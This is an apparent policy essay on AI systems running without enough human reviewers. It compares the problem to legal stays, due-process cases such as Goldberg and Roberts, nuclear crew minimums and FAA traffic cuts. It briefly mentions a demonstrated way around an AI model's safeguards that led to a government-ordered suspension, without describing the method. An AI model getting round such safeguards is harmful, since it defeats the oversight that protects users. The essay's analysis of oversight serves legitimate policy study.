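Suppose the benefits service has never audited its software, and estimates of its error rate range from 2% to 20%. A claimant can't show that the termination is probably wrong, and the service can't show that stopping the payment at once is safe. The outcome therefore depends on who has the burden of proof. The payment stops if the claimant must justify a pause, and it continues if the service must justify stopping it at once.

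Those who choose the default may know little about its effects. Justice Anthony Kennedy, who agreed with the result in *Nken*, observed that nobody had given the Court figures on how many stays judges granted or how often the people who got them went on to win. The government could say only that the Ninth Circuit appeals court seemed to grant stays "quite frequently". An agency that tracked both numbers for its own holds could see whether its default was working badly and change it.

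The outcome depends on whether someone has to object, as well as on who bears the burden of proof. If one in ten of the 58 wrongly targeted claimants objects, about six keep their money under the general German rule and 52 lose it. If the service instead holds every termination until a caseworker approves it, all 58 keep their money, but payments to the other 662 also continue. For people who are ill or don't understand the letter, the duty to object may matter more than the burden of proof. The manager's ten-day setting at the smaller office also relied on someone objecting, since it treated silence as consent.

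Exceptions can also weaken a default. According to *The Appeal Procedure Under the Administrative Court Rules*, on the German government's service portal, several statutes have restricted the suspensive effect of appeals. By the mid-1980s, German authorities regularly ordered immediate execution when they approved large projects such as nuclear plants and airports. Requiring written reasons gives a court something to check, but a busy authority can write similar reasons each time.

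AI systems usually seem to keep running by default, even where nobody has chosen that. Perez had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found no stop in roughly 80% of them. People probably intervene more often than that figure suggests, because when somebody stops a system in time, there may be no incident to record.

### Must the person be heard first?

For some government benefits, the US Constitution sets the default. The Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New Yorkers on welfare. Before stopping their payments, the city gave them seven days' notice and let them send a written statement to a senior official. They could argue their case in person only after the payments had stopped.

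The Court held that a hearing after benefits ended came too late. A person wrongly cut off from welfare has nothing to live on while waiting, and having to find money for food and rent makes it harder to contest the decision. The city therefore had to offer an oral hearing first, with a chance to question adverse witnesses. The official deciding the case had to be impartial and uninvolved in the original decision. New York argued that later hearings would save money and staff time, since most people never contested a termination. The Court replied that the city could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly and using its staff well. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying people money it had never owed them.

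Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, even though a final decision took more than a year. The Court weighed the claimant's interest, the risk of error under the existing procedure together with the probable value of extra safeguards, and the government's interest, including cost. Disability benefits did not depend on financial need, and most decisions relied on doctors' written reports, so a hearing was less likely to prevent errors. Claimants who won would also receive the benefits they had missed. The Court added that money spent on people who turn out to be ineligible may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

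Justice William Brennan wrote in his dissent that a lender had foreclosed on the home of Eldridge, the claimant, that creditors had repossessed the family's furniture, and that Eldridge, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed. Back pay could not have undone much of that harm.

The parties also disagreed about how often officials got these decisions wrong. Reviewers reversed 58.6% of the decisions that claimants appealed after a first reconsideration, but the overall reversal rate was only 3.3%. The overall rate is low partly because it misses errors that nobody appeals. The rate among appeals may overstate the problem, since people with strong cases are more likely to persist and could submit new medical evidence. An agency that reports how often claimants overturn its AI-assisted decisions will have the same problem, and a random audit would be better evidence than either rate.

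The imaginary service pays people on low incomes, so it is closer to *Goldberg*. In the United States, if a claimant asked for a hearing and the service had nobody to hold it, the service would have to keep paying. *Goldberg* gives less protection to claimants who don't ask for a hearing.

*Mathews* would not help the service much either. Before Eldridge's payments stopped, a doctor and a trained evaluator had assessed his condition. The agency had told him its reasons and invited a reply, and a federal examiner had then reviewed the decision. The Court held that a full hearing could come after these steps, so the case does not establish that an agency may stop a payment when nobody has examined the file.

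### Stopping too much

Courts sometimes leave a rule in force after finding it defective. In Allied-Signal v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (1993), a federal appeals court in Washington found that the commission had not properly explained parts of the rule that set its licensees' annual fees. If the court had struck down the rule, the commission would have had to refund fees it might never have been able to collect again. The court left the fees in place and sent the rule back for a better explanation, a remedy called remand without vacatur. To decide whether to use this remedy, a court weighs how serious the defects are, and so how much doubt they cast on the agency's choice, against the disruption from a change that may itself prove temporary.

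The inspectors took much the same approach when they told the IRS to finish its impact assessments without telling it to switch anything off. This approach makes sense when the missing assessment will probably confirm that the system is sound, but less so when the missing safeguard was catching mistakes, because those mistakes will reach people until the safeguard is restored. The agency also has little reason to hurry without a deadline.

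Courts have also blocked suspensions that were too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in April 2010, killing 11 workers, the US Interior Department halted new drilling in water deeper than 500 feet for six months. Companies that served the rigs sued, in Hornbeck Offshore Services v. Salazar. In June, Judge Martin Feldman issued an injunction against the moratorium. He found that the department had not explained how one rig's failure showed that every other deepwater rig was dangerous, or why it had chosen 500 feet as the cutoff.

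The companies gained little, because the litigation changed the department's reasons for the pause more than it shortened the pause. In July the department replaced the first moratorium with one defined by the type of drilling equipment, which covered much the same rigs. It lifted the second moratorium in October. Feldman later held the department in contempt for how it had responded to his injunction, but an appeals court reversed him in 2012 because the injunction had not forbidden a new moratorium.

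The benefits service could make a similar mistake by switching off all of its software because it lacks caseworkers to review terminations. But *Hornbeck* is a poor argument against holding the terminations themselves. Feldman objected that the other rigs might have been perfectly safe, whereas each of the 720 files is known to lack a review.

Some AI services are hard to suspend only partly. Perez recounts that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, after somebody had demonstrated a way around the safeguards. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Once it had trained a filter against the demonstrated method, it restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. A benefits office would have the same problem if its software could not pause terminations without also stopping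 the reminders.

### Who pays for a mistaken pause?

A party can lose a great deal by obeying a preliminary injunction that turns out to be wrong. Rule 65(c) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure therefore requires the applicant to provide security, usually a bond. If the court later finds that it should not have granted the injunction, the other side can recover its losses, usually up to the bond's value. The judge sets the amount and often asks for only a token sum from plaintiffs who are poor or who sue in the public interest. The federal government doesn't have to provide security.

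A bond makes applicants consider the losses a pause will cause other people, but it also shuts out those who can't pay. A claimant who needs a monthly allowance to buy food can't guarantee the state against a year of overpayments, and if the office demanded that guarantee, almost nobody could ask for a pause. The German code is more flexible because section 80 lets a court require security before restoring a pause but doesn't oblige it to.

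The same idea could work in reverse. An agency that wanted to keep terminating payments without enough caseworkers might have to set money aside for people it wrongly cut off, and promptly cover their late rent and bank charges as well as the missed allowance. The agency would then bear the cost of the risk it chose to take, although compensation wouldn't restore a home that a family had already lost.

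### Where the comparison breaks down

A court that grants a stay expects to rule eventually. In *Nken*, Roberts described the purpose of a stay as giving judges enough time to decide. A benefits service with a hiring freeze and a growing backlog may have no prospect of reviewing the cases it puts on hold. The hold then amounts to a decision to continue most of the payments that would otherwise have ended, and someone with the authority to make that policy should have to defend it openly.

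Hearings can fall behind in ordinary legal systems too. New York's rules in the *Goldberg* case required a hearing within 10 working days of a request and a decision within 12 more, but counsel conceded at oral argument that these deadlines were not being met. To prevent an endless pause, German law provides that if the person loses at first instance, the pause ends three months after the deadline for giving reasons for the next appeal. That works because a court has already examined the case at least once. If an AI hold expired after three months, the termination would take effect before anyone had reviewed it.

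Stays also work best for single disputes. *Nken* calls for an individual judgement in each case, and a service that can't review 720 files a day can't weigh four factors for each of them. German courts have a partial solution for large numbers of similar cases. According to the Federal Ministry of Justice and Consumer Protection's translation of the code, when more than twenty proceedings challenge the same official measure, a court may try one or several suitable ones first and suspend the rest. The service could likewise have caseworkers carefully examine a sample of files. If they found few mistakes where the tax and employment records agreed and many where they conflicted, the service could release most of the first group and hold the second. It would still need some caseworkers, and it would wrongly cut off a few people in the first group whose files nobody had read.

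A judge who decides on a stay has no stake in the result, but the manager who decides whether to pause the software also has to meet the savings target. A court also waits for somebody to apply, and the people whose payments the service stops may not know that a caseworker was supposed to read their file, or that nobody did.

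## Is a shortage of staff or money an excuse, and who must pay?

An agency with too few caseworkers usually says it has no money to hire more. Governments have made the same argument in court about defence lawyers, prison doctors and language teachers. Judges have mostly rejected this excuse, but they disagree about what to order. An order to stop an activity can hurt people who did nothing to cause the shortage.

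### A court with no lawyers to appoint

The closest parallel to missing AI oversight is probably the Oregon Supreme Court's *State v. Roberts* (2026). In 2021 prosecutors charged Allen Rex Roberts with using and possessing a stolen vehicle. A court dismissed the charges in October 2022 because the state could not find him a lawyer, and prosecutors brought them again in April 2024. Roberts qualified for a publicly funded lawyer, and the judge appointed the Oregon Public Defense Commission, the agency responsible for providing one, as a placeholder, but it had nobody to send. Roberts still had to come to court and could not leave Oregon without permission. In December a volunteer lawyer asked the judge to dismiss the case. The judge refused, saying the case was in "suspended animation" because of a failure of the system.

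The state conceded that Roberts should have had a real lawyer, but argued that it had not violated his rights in the meantime because it had paused the case. It said a defendant needs a lawyer only at "critical stages", such as police questioning or a court hearing, and that a judge could keep postponing those until a lawyer was free.

The court unanimously disagreed. The pause left Roberts under restrictions, with no lawyer to challenge them. Nobody was collecting evidence for him or negotiating an early end to the case, while the prosecutors could keep preparing their case. The longer this lasted, the more pressure he would feel to give up his right to a lawyer to get the case moving. A hold on an AI system's output can do similar damage. If the system freezes a bank account on suspicion of fraud and nobody is there to review the freeze, the customer still can't use the account while the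 final decision is postponed.

The commission told the court that Oregon did not have enough defence lawyers. The court accepted that the shortage was real but did not accept it as a justification. It also declined to tell the legislature how to end the shortage, and limited the prosecution instead. Once an eligible defendant has gone without a lawyer for more than 60 consecutive days in a misdemeanour case, or 90 in a felony case, the judge must ordinarily dismiss the charges. Prosecutors may file them again when the state can provide a lawyer.

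Roberts had asked for a limit of 30 days. The state wanted judges to dismiss only where an unreasonable delay had done incurable harm to a particular defendant. The court based its numbers partly on Oregon's targets, which call for 75% of misdemeanour cases to end within 60 days and 75% of felony cases within 90, but admitted that any limit involved judgement. A judge may dismiss sooner for reasons specific to the case, and need not dismiss if the defendant missed a court date during the period or in "truly extraordinary circumstances". A general shortage of lawyers can hardly count as extraordinary, since the court wrote the rule in response to one.

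### What the Oregon rule changed

Two state court administrators counted 1,465 cases that might qualify for dismissal on the day of the ruling, or 65% of the cases without a lawyer (Cozine and Roeser, *State v. Roberts*, 2026). None involved murder or the serious violent and sexual crimes that carry mandatory minimum sentences. Courts dismissed 1,276 cases in February and between 137 and 262 in each of the next five months, according to the Oregon Public Defense Commission's *Commission Meeting* (2026). Multnomah Circuit Court (2026), in the county that includes most of Portland, put the total number of dismissals state-wide at 2,119 by 27 July.

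Prosecutors had refiled 451 of the dismissed cases by the end of July, and in 66 of those the defendant again had no lawyer. Multnomah's prosecutors refiled 15% of their dismissed cases and rural Douglas County's refiled 62%, although 29% of the Douglas defendants then had no lawyer. Some dismissals were permanent because about 11% of the eligible cases were minor misdemeanours that prosecutors cannot refile, and in Roberts's case the time limit for bringing charges had expired.

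The day after the ruling, two district attorneys, Barton and Vasquez (2026), objected in *Reaction to Oregon Supreme Court ruling* that it would hurt victims and the public, since the eligible cases included drug trafficking and strangulation. They also rejected the shortage as an excuse, arguing that Oregon was spending almost four times the national average per person on public defence and that prosecutors were filing 15% fewer cases than before the crisis. Carl Macpherson, who runs Multnomah's largest public defence organisation, replied that prosecutors and courts were overburdened too, and that blaming defenders was unfair (Jefferson Public Radio's *Prosecutors raise alarm about dismissed cases after Oregon Supreme Court ruling* (2026)).

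If the district attorneys are right about the money, the state has even less reason to leave defendants waiting. Their point about victims is harder to answer, because a victim of strangulation has no control over the defence commission or its hiring but still loses the prosecution when the commission fails.

The rule brought some lawyers. The *2026 Legislative Session Report* (Taylor, 2026) records that legislators moved the start date of six state-employed defence lawyers from July to March. They also approved two more lawyers, five support staff and two coordinators who match cases with lawyers. But the commission had requested the first six before the ruling, and all the money came from elsewhere in its budget. In April, Multnomah's court started a docket for cases that the parties could settle quickly. The docket resolved 56% of its cases, compared with about 28% on an earlier version,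 though the court lists capacity as a challenge.

In December 2026, OPB's *Oregon Public Defense Commission has more work to do, audit says* (2026) reported that 787 people were without a lawyer, down from 4,117 in February 2025. It's hard to say how much of this fall the ruling caused. Wilson and Dake's *Criminal charges must be dismissed if defendant can’t get a lawyer* (2026) reported that the number had already dropped 32% by the end of 2025 under the commission's new director, Ken Sanchagrin. Sanchagrin's *Director’s Report* (2026) attributed the steep fall in February mainly to dismissals. Between February and July, dismissals under the ruling accounted for 22% of the cases that left the waiting list. Governor Tina Kotek credits her management changes (Merison, *Oregon public defense backlog drops 66%, Governor Kotek says*, 2026). Marion County reduced its shortage partly by letting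 lawyers take cases on scheduled days instead of at random, a change that began about a year before the ruling, according to OPB's *Months of work later, Marion County no longer in public defense crisis* (2026).

To meet a deadline, a state might also appoint lawyers who are already too busy. Two weeks after *Roberts*, a county judge ruled that two non-profit defender organisations could refuse cases beyond their capacity. Bartholomew (2026), in *2 public defense nonprofits allowed to limit caseloads, Oregon judge rules*, reports that the same judge had already found it unconstitutional for the commission's contracts to penalise such refusals. If the ruling survives an expected appeal, the state can't meet its 60-day limit by overloading those two organisations.

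The December audit also found that the commission had no way of knowing whether the lawyers it paid were doing the work they billed for, or how well they were doing it. The figure of 787 counts only people with no lawyer, so it leaves out anyone whose lawyer did the job badly. A benefits agency that reported only how many files it had assigned to a reviewer would have the same problem.

### The Massachusetts protocol

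Massachusetts had adopted a similar rule two decades earlier. In Lavallee v. Justices in the Hampden Superior Court (2004), private lawyers in one county were turning down court appointments because the state paid so little. The state's highest court ordered that defendants be released after seven days in jail without a lawyer, and that charges be dismissed after 45 days without one, again with the option of refiling. It left the rates of pay to the legislature, which raised them that year and again in 2005.

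The shortage returned in May 2025, when many private lawyers in the Boston area stopped taking new cases because of a dispute over pay. In July a justice of the same court put the Lavallee protocol into effect in two counties, and later that month a Boston judge dismissed more than 120 cases in one day. In August the governor signed a law that raised the lawyers' pay by $20 an hour over two years and funded several hundred more public defenders. The sequence suggests that dismissals can get a legislature to act quickly, although the work stoppage also put pressure on it.

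Massachusetts and Oregon both set a shorter limit for people in jail than for people at liberty. In Oregon, a separate federal order requires jails to release most defendants who have waited seven days for a lawyer. A similar rule for AI could allow a few hours to review a frozen bank account and several weeks to review a small overpayment. The Massachusetts protocol applies only after a judge finds a shortage and activates it, which in 2025 happened more than five weeks after the stoppage began. Oregon's rule always applies in every county, so a judge only has to count days.

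### Scarce money and the choice of remedy

In *Watson v. City of Memphis* (1963), a case about segregated parks, the U.S. Supreme Court held that a city may not withhold constitutional rights to save money. *Goldberg* follows the same principle by requiring a hearing, despite the expense, before welfare benefits are ended. But when a court finds a violation, the available money and staff still affect its choice of remedy.

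Brown v. Plata (2011) concerned California prisons that held about twice as many people as they were designed for. As many as a quarter of the posts for physicians and more than half of those for psychiatrists were vacant, and prisoners were dying of treatable conditions. For years, judges had ordered the state to improve care. The Supreme Court voted five to four to uphold an order to reduce the prison population to 137.5% of design capacity within two years. The state could comply by building prisons, transferring people or releasing them, but its budget crisis made much new building unlikely.

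The cap in *Plata* is a form of throttling. When the state could not supply enough doctors for its prisoners, the judges ordered it to hold fewer prisoners. Congress permits such a cap only after a less intrusive order has failed, and requires judges to give substantial weight to public safety. Justice Samuel Alito warned in his dissent, much as the Oregon prosecutors did later, that early releases would create more crime victims. California met the cap in 2015, after judges extended the deadline.

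The Court was more reluctant to intervene in Horne v. Flores (2009). A federal judge had found that Arizona was spending too little on teaching English to pupils who didn't speak it, and imposed fines that grew to more than $20 million before the legislature passed a new funding law. An appeals court cancelled the fines. The Supreme Court, again by five votes to four, held that the lower courts had focused too much on money. Federal law required "appropriate action" to help the pupils but set no level of spending, so better teaching methods and management might also satisfy it. The majority added that when a judge orders money for one programme, other programmes often lose it, and that officials sometimes welcome a lawsuit that wins them a larger budget.

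The reasoning in *Horne* would support ordering a benefits service to stop unreviewed terminations rather than ordering it to hire 30 caseworkers. The service might find a cheaper solution, such as clearer files that take less time to check. But a court that never looks at staffing can fail to notice that review is only nominal, as when 20 caseworkers sign off 1,200 files a day.

Courts can also excuse an individual when they would not excuse the institution. In Youngberg v. Romeo (1982), about a man confined in a state institution for people with intellectual disabilities, the Supreme Court said that professionals are not personally liable for damages if a tight budget kept them from meeting normal standards. The same distinction would protect a caseworker with 60 files a day from blame for a workload that a manager set.

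Some courts give the state more time. In October 2026, Idaho's Supreme Court voted three to two to end an 11-year-old lawsuit over the state's overloaded public defenders. Boise State Public Radio's *Idaho Supreme Court upholds dismissal of long running public defense lawsuit* (2026) reports that the majority wanted to let a new statewide defender office get going, because legislators had replaced the whole system rather than just promising to improve it. Justice Cynthia Meyer objected in her dissent that the new office had not yet proved it could solve the problem. Civil liberties lawyers said that hundreds, perhaps thousands, of defendants had gone without a lawyer in the office's first months.

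### How far the analogy reaches

Most of these cases are about constitutional rights against the state. The duty to supervise an AI system more often comes from a statute, a contract or a company's own promise, and it often binds a private firm. A constitutional court can rule that a right outranks the budget, but when a statute creates the duty, legislators can write an excuse for shortages into it. Colorado's legislators did this by requiring human review only where it is "commercially reasonable".

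Courts needn't invent such an exception where a statute has none, as with Article 26 of the EU's AI Act. *Horne* was about a statute, and the majority didn't suggest that Arizona could ignore it for lack of money. The Court only gave the state more freedom in how to comply.

A statute can also prevent an official from creating the shortage, as a recent American dispute shows. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, in whatever amount its director determines is reasonably necessary. The acting director, Russell Vought, declined to ask for more, arguing that the Federal Reserve was running at a loss and had nothing to give. In September 2026 Judge Ann Aiken rejected that argument and held that he must request what the bureau needs (National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*). Most agencies can't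 use this ruling because they get only what legislators appropriate. It would help a benefits agency only if the law gave it a similar right to draw on a fund to pay reviewers.

A supplier that has promised in a contract to provide ten trained reviewers is usually still bound if they turn out to be expensive, unless the contract makes an exception. The customer can also agree to change the promise, and the people whose cases the reviewers check typically have no say. Voluntary commitments are weaker, because a company can often rewrite its own policy when it becomes inconvenient.

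A private firm has less of an excuse than a state in one respect. California has to run prisons and Oregon has to prosecute serious crime, but a lender doesn't have to use software to refuse loans. If it can't afford to supervise the software, it can go back to its old method. A public benefits agency falls between the two, because it must decide who gets benefits but can choose whether to use AI to do it.

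*Roberts* also reached the court only because a volunteer lawyer took the case. People without a lawyer are poorly placed to complain that they lack one, much like the benefit claimants who don't know that nobody read their files.

### Who should bear the cost?

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the cost of an accident should generally fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Under this test, different organisations would pay for different parts of the problem when oversight is missing. It also matters who profits from the AI system and who controls the staffing.

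| Who might pay | What they gain from the system | What they can fix cheaply | Control over staffing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer | Lower labour costs, faster decisions | Caseload, hiring, the choice to use the system at all | Direct, within its budget |
| Provider | Sales and fees | Error rate, clarity of files, built-in limits | None over the deployer's staff |
| Government that requires oversight | Public protection, and savings if it is also the deployer | Funding, shared training, realistic deadlines | Indirect, through budgets and rules |
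| Affected people | Sometimes faster decisions | Very little, beyond correcting their own records | None |

Affected people are the worst candidates to pay on every count, but they pay whenever nobody else does. Suppose a caseworker costs the imaginary state-wide benefits service $75,000 a year. At 24 reviews a day on 230 working days, a review costs about $14, and the 30 missing caseworkers would cost $2.25 million a year. Of the 720 terminations that get no proper review each day, about 58 are mistaken. If each mistake costs a claimant one monthly allowance of $300, claimants lose about $4 million a year, before counting late rent or bank charges. The caseworkers would be worth hiring if they prevented a little over half of that loss.

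The service could also easily afford the reviewers. About 662 of the 720 terminations are correct, and each saves $300 a month, far more than the cost of a review. The shortage persists because the savings go to the state treasury while the salaries come from an office with a hiring freeze. Legislators could fix this by letting the service spend a small share of the savings on reviewers. They would have to set the amount in advance, since a reviewer whose salary depends on the number of terminations has a reason to approve them.

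The deployer should usually pay for routine oversight because it chose to use the system, benefits from it, and is the only one that can decide how many files a caseworker gets. It can also reduce the cost by using the system less. But if the deployer had to pay for all oversight, the provider could sell systems that are needlessly hard to check.

The provider can often reduce the need for reviewers more cheaply than the deployer can hire them. If clearer files cut a careful review from 12 minutes to 9, the service would need about 38 caseworkers instead of 50, saving over $900,000 a year. The provider pays for the redesign once and can sell it to every customer. Someone would have to test whether the quicker reviews still catch as many mistakes, because in experiments new displays have sped up checking without improving final decisions. A provider that charges for each recommendation also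 earns more by overloading caseworkers, and a flat fee removes that incentive.

Governments have the strongest duty to pay when they run the system themselves. A legislature that requires human review of benefit terminations and then cuts the reviewers' jobs has caused the shortage. The case for subsidising private companies is weaker, because taxpayers would be covering the companies' own business costs. Governments might still sensibly fund things that many deployers can share, such as training courses and test files with planted errors.

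Unfunded mandates, duties that a government imposes without paying for them, don't fit clearly into either category. In the United States, a 1995 law requires the Congressional Budget Office to estimate what many of them will cost states and businesses, but Congress can still impose them. An underfunded agency might appoint reviewers in name only or classify its software as low-risk. Several federal agencies did the latter around OMB's deadline, though their reasons are not always clear. The federal cuts also suggest that one-time funding isn't enough, because an agency can be fully staffed when it launches a system and lose its reviewers a year later.

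### Small deployers and outsourced duties

Small organisations have a better argument than large ones that oversight costs too much, although they often have less to review. A letting agency whose software rejects ten applicants a week needs about two hours of review time. The harder problem is that its only trained reviewer may be on holiday. Several agencies could share a reviewer, or a trade association could employ one. Buying reviews from the software's provider would be simpler, but the provider has a reason to avoid finding fault with its own product. If the agency can't afford two hours of review a week in any of these ways, it could afford the software only by leaving rejected applicants to bear the harm from unreviewed mistakes.

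Deployers may also try to transfer the duty by contract. In West v. Atkins (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court held that North Carolina still had a constitutional duty to provide medical care to its prisoners after hiring a private doctor to treat them. A benefits agency that outsources its reviews should likewise expect to remain responsible for them, and Article 26 places its duties on the deployer regardless of who employs the reviewers. The contract can still decide who pays, for instance by requiring the contractor to reimburse the agency for wrongful terminations, but that money arrives after the harm, and only if the contractor is still solvent.

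Oregon's experience suggests that the terms of such contracts matter too. The two defender organisations complained that the commission had turned a maximum caseload into a quota. Their lawyers then risked their funding if they kept to a safe workload. A contract for AI oversight could create the same conflict if it paid for each file reviewed and charged a penalty for each file the reviewers declined. It would be safer to pay trained reviewers for their time and require the deployer to slow the software when the reviewers reach their limit.

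### Fines and the incentive to hire

A fine encourages hiring only if the expected fine is larger than the savings from leaving posts empty. Suppose a European bank saves €1.8 million a year by not filling 30 reviewer posts, and has a 5% annual chance of being fined. The fine would have to exceed €36 million to remove the gain. The AI Act's maximum for deployers is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, so only a bank with turnover above €1.2 billion could be fined that much. For small and medium-sized companies, the maximum is whichever is lower. If the chance of a fine rose to 20%, the necessary fine would fall to €9 million, so regular inspections could do more than a higher maximum.

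Fines work less well on public agencies, even in countries that don't exempt them. An agency pays the fine out of public money, possibly from the budget that would have hired the reviewers. A fine can also lead staff to focus on the wrong errors. A US law will make states pay for high error rates in food aid, but those rates count only payments that are too large or too small. The Agriculture Department records wrongful denials and terminations in a separate rate, which carries no such charge. The law therefore gives states a stronger reason to buy software that finds overpayments than to employ people who would notice when the software wrongly ends a family's aid.

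An automatic hold avoids some of these problems because it requires no investigation and no estimate of the harm. If the benefits service must hold the 720 terminations it can't review each day, each day's batch means it keeps paying about $200,000 a month to people who are no longer entitled to it. That is roughly 20 times what the 30 missing caseworkers would cost for a day. The treasury would notice fairly soon and might lift the hiring freeze.

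An agency has much less incentive to fix a shortage when the stop mainly hurts somebody else. Oregon's dismissals fell heavily on victims, and they shortened the waiting list, which made the shortage look smaller without any lawyer being hired. A hold on new benefit applications would have the same defect, because the agency would save money while applicants waited. The agency would therefore need some other penalty, such as having to make provisional payments after a fixed number of days.

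Bauer has proposed a formal model of a different kind of penalty, in which a company that sells human backup for AI work promises to pay its client if the backup fails. A client can't easily see whether the company keeps capable people on hand, and a large enough promise would be a signal, because a company without such people couldn't afford to make it. Let *v* be the value of the job and θ the chance that the client can prove a failure. The promised payment *L* then has to satisfy three conditions:

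- *L* ≥ *v*/θ, so that it fully compensates the client on average;
- *L* ≤ the money the company can actually pay;
- *L* ≤ *m* × *v*, where *m* is the largest multiple of the loss that a court will enforce.

If a job is worth $1 million and the client can prove half of all failures, the promised payment must be at least $2 million. A court that enforces only compensation (*m* = 1) would cut it to $1 million, and the promise would no longer work as a signal. The share of failures the client can prove (θ) falls further when the company checks AI work with the same model that produced it, because the checker tends to miss the same errors.

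Bauer's main idea is that *m* depends on itself. English courts, for example, may enforce a payment larger than the loss if it protects a legitimate interest, and keeping human experts available might count as one. But Bauer argues that this interest exists only if clients can identify and pay for real backup, which they can do only if courts already enforce such payments. The market can therefore settle into a state where courts enforce them and backup survives, or one where courts allow only compensation and nobody can credibly sell backup. If insurers withdraw cover for long enough, the market may fall into the second state and stay there after cover returns.

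The conclusion follows from the assumptions, and Bauer has had a computer check part of the proof. But the assumptions are doubtful as a description of current law. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised human backup as a legitimate interest, and chose the model's main legal parameters by calibration instead of estimating them from data. Bauer also runs a compliance firm. Under the model, US courts will enforce only compensation anyway. The model also deals with promises between businesses, so regulators can't use it to decide how large a fine to set.

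Bauer also notes a practical alternative that is consistent with the model. The parties can make the backup itself a contractual obligation, instead of relying on a large payment after something goes wrong. A benefits agency could pay its contractor only for shifts with 30 trained reviewers present, and test those reviewers with planted errors. The agency would then learn of a shortage the day it started, while it could still pause benefit terminations.

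## How do other safety-critical fields respond when people are missing?

Nuclear plants and air traffic control have dealt with missing staff for decades, and some of their rules are far more specific than anything in AI law. Rules limit how many hours a nuclear plant may run with part of its crew absent, and air traffic managers can cut flights to a number the controllers on duty can handle. Driverless car companies have a newer version of the problem, because a car sometimes needs an answer from a remote worker who is busy with other cars.

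### A control room below its minimum

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission set minimum crew sizes for American reactors in 1983, after the accident at Three Mile Island. Its rule, 10 CFR 50.54(m), requires a plant with one operating reactor to have at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on site. A senior operator must be in the control room whenever the reactor is running, and another licensed person must be at the controls.

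The NRC's standard technical specifications, a template for the conditions in each plant's licence, allow a plant to run with fewer than the minimum crew for up to two hours if someone is unexpectedly absent, provided it acts immediately to fill the gap. This grace period applies only to the number of people on site, so the senior operator still can't leave the control room, even briefly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* (1995) describes seven lapses between 1992 and 1994. In the shortest, all the licensed operators at the H. B. Robinson plant stepped away from the controls for five to ten seconds while the reactor was at full power. In some cases, the commission took action against individual operators as well as their employers.

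The plants traced these lapses to mistakes and poor communication. At Hope Creek, two supervisors left the control room by different exits, each believing the other had stayed. At Byron, the control room had no senior operator for about 22 minutes, and the remaining operators realised this only when a colleague called to speak to one. Both a plant and an office that oversees AI can have enough staff and still leave the essential post empty at a handover.

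Nuclear plants usually get more time to restore equipment than to replace missing staff. Their technical specifications contain limiting conditions for operation, which list what must be working while a reactor runs. In the template for Westinghouse reactors, a plant that loses one of its two emergency diesel generators ordinarily has 72 hours to repair it. If the plant misses that deadline, it must reach hot standby within 6 hours and cold shutdown within 36. If both generators fail, the plant has two hours to restore one. When a plant does not meet a limiting condition and no listed response applies, it must begin acting within one hour, then reach hot standby within 7 hours, hot shutdown within 13 and cold shutdown within 37.

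This timed shutdown doesn't start automatically when the two hours allowed for replacing a missing operator run out, because crew minimums are not limiting conditions. The plant is then in violation, and the NRC can penalise it or order it to shut down. Shutting down a reactor also takes operators, so a plant has to do it while it still has enough of them.

Nuclear plants also cannot cover every gap with overtime. In an example from the NRC's *Frequently Asked Questions About Managing Fatigue*, a plant needs a waiver to keep a worker on duty for more than 16 hours, and a supervisor must assess the worker within the four hours before they pass that limit.

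In an emergency, a plant may depart from its licence conditions if public safety immediately requires it and no permitted action would protect people equally well. For newer reactors, the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, requires approval from at least a senior operator or a similarly qualified person. Unlike the waivers in OMB's rule for federal AI, this exception doesn't cover a requirement that merely impedes the plant's operations.

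Newer reactors may need fewer operators because they automate more. Their owners can propose a crew that suits the design, but the eCFR requires them to support it with an analysis of what people will have to do.

### Cutting flights to match the controllers

Air traffic managers treat a controller's attention as a limit on traffic. Each sector of US airspace has a maximum aircraft count, called the Monitor Alert Parameter, above which software warns that the sector may be overloaded. An older formula assumed that each aircraft takes 36 seconds of a controller's time. If aircraft spend an average of 12 minutes (720 seconds) in a sector, a controller can handle 720 ÷ 36 = 20 of them at once. The Federal Aviation Administration has since adopted a more detailed model of workload, which it describes in *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*.

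Under the FAA's *Monitor Alert Parameter*, managers should look 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead so they have time to reroute flights before a sector fills. They can lower the number of aircraft that triggers an alert when bad weather or broken equipment makes each aircraft harder to handle. If a sector is repeatedly overloaded and the local facility can't fix the problem, the facility refers it to a regional office, which must produce a draft plan within 60 days.

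When a facility is short of air traffic controllers, the FAA can slow or stop flights for a few hours. It halted departures from Chicago O'Hare for this reason at 10:40 a.m. on 23 November 2026. Aero Crew News' *FAA Temporarily Grounded Departures at O'Hare Citing Staffing Shortfall* (2026) reports that delays averaged 15 minutes by 11:21.

The FAA went much further in November 2025, when it planned to cut air traffic by 10% during a government shutdown. The shutdown had begun on 1 October, and controllers were working without pay. Some stayed at home or took other jobs. Daly, Funk and Yamat (2025), in *FAA plans to reduce air traffic by 10%*, found that the average number of facilities warning of possible staff shortages at weekends rose from 8.3 earlier in the year to 26.2 during the shutdown.

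The FAA's *Emergency Order Establishing Operating Limitations on the Use of Navigable Airspace* (2025) required airlines to cut scheduled domestic flights between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m. at 40 busy airports. The cut began at 4% on 7 November and was due to reach 10% a week later. Airlines could face fines of up to $75,000 for each flight above the limit. The order also let understaffed facilities stop services such as practice approaches and support for parachute flights, and it moved commercial space launches to nighttime.

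The cuts never reached 10%. The FAA had been tracking "staffing triggers", which WMAL, a Washington radio station, describes as warnings that a facility has fewer controllers than its planned minimum. The number of triggers fell quickly as the shutdown ended on 12 November. The counts in the table come from two FAA press releases, one for 11 and 12 November (FAA, 2025) and one for the other days (FAA, 2025).

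| Date in November 2025 | Required cut in flights | Staffing triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4% | 81 |
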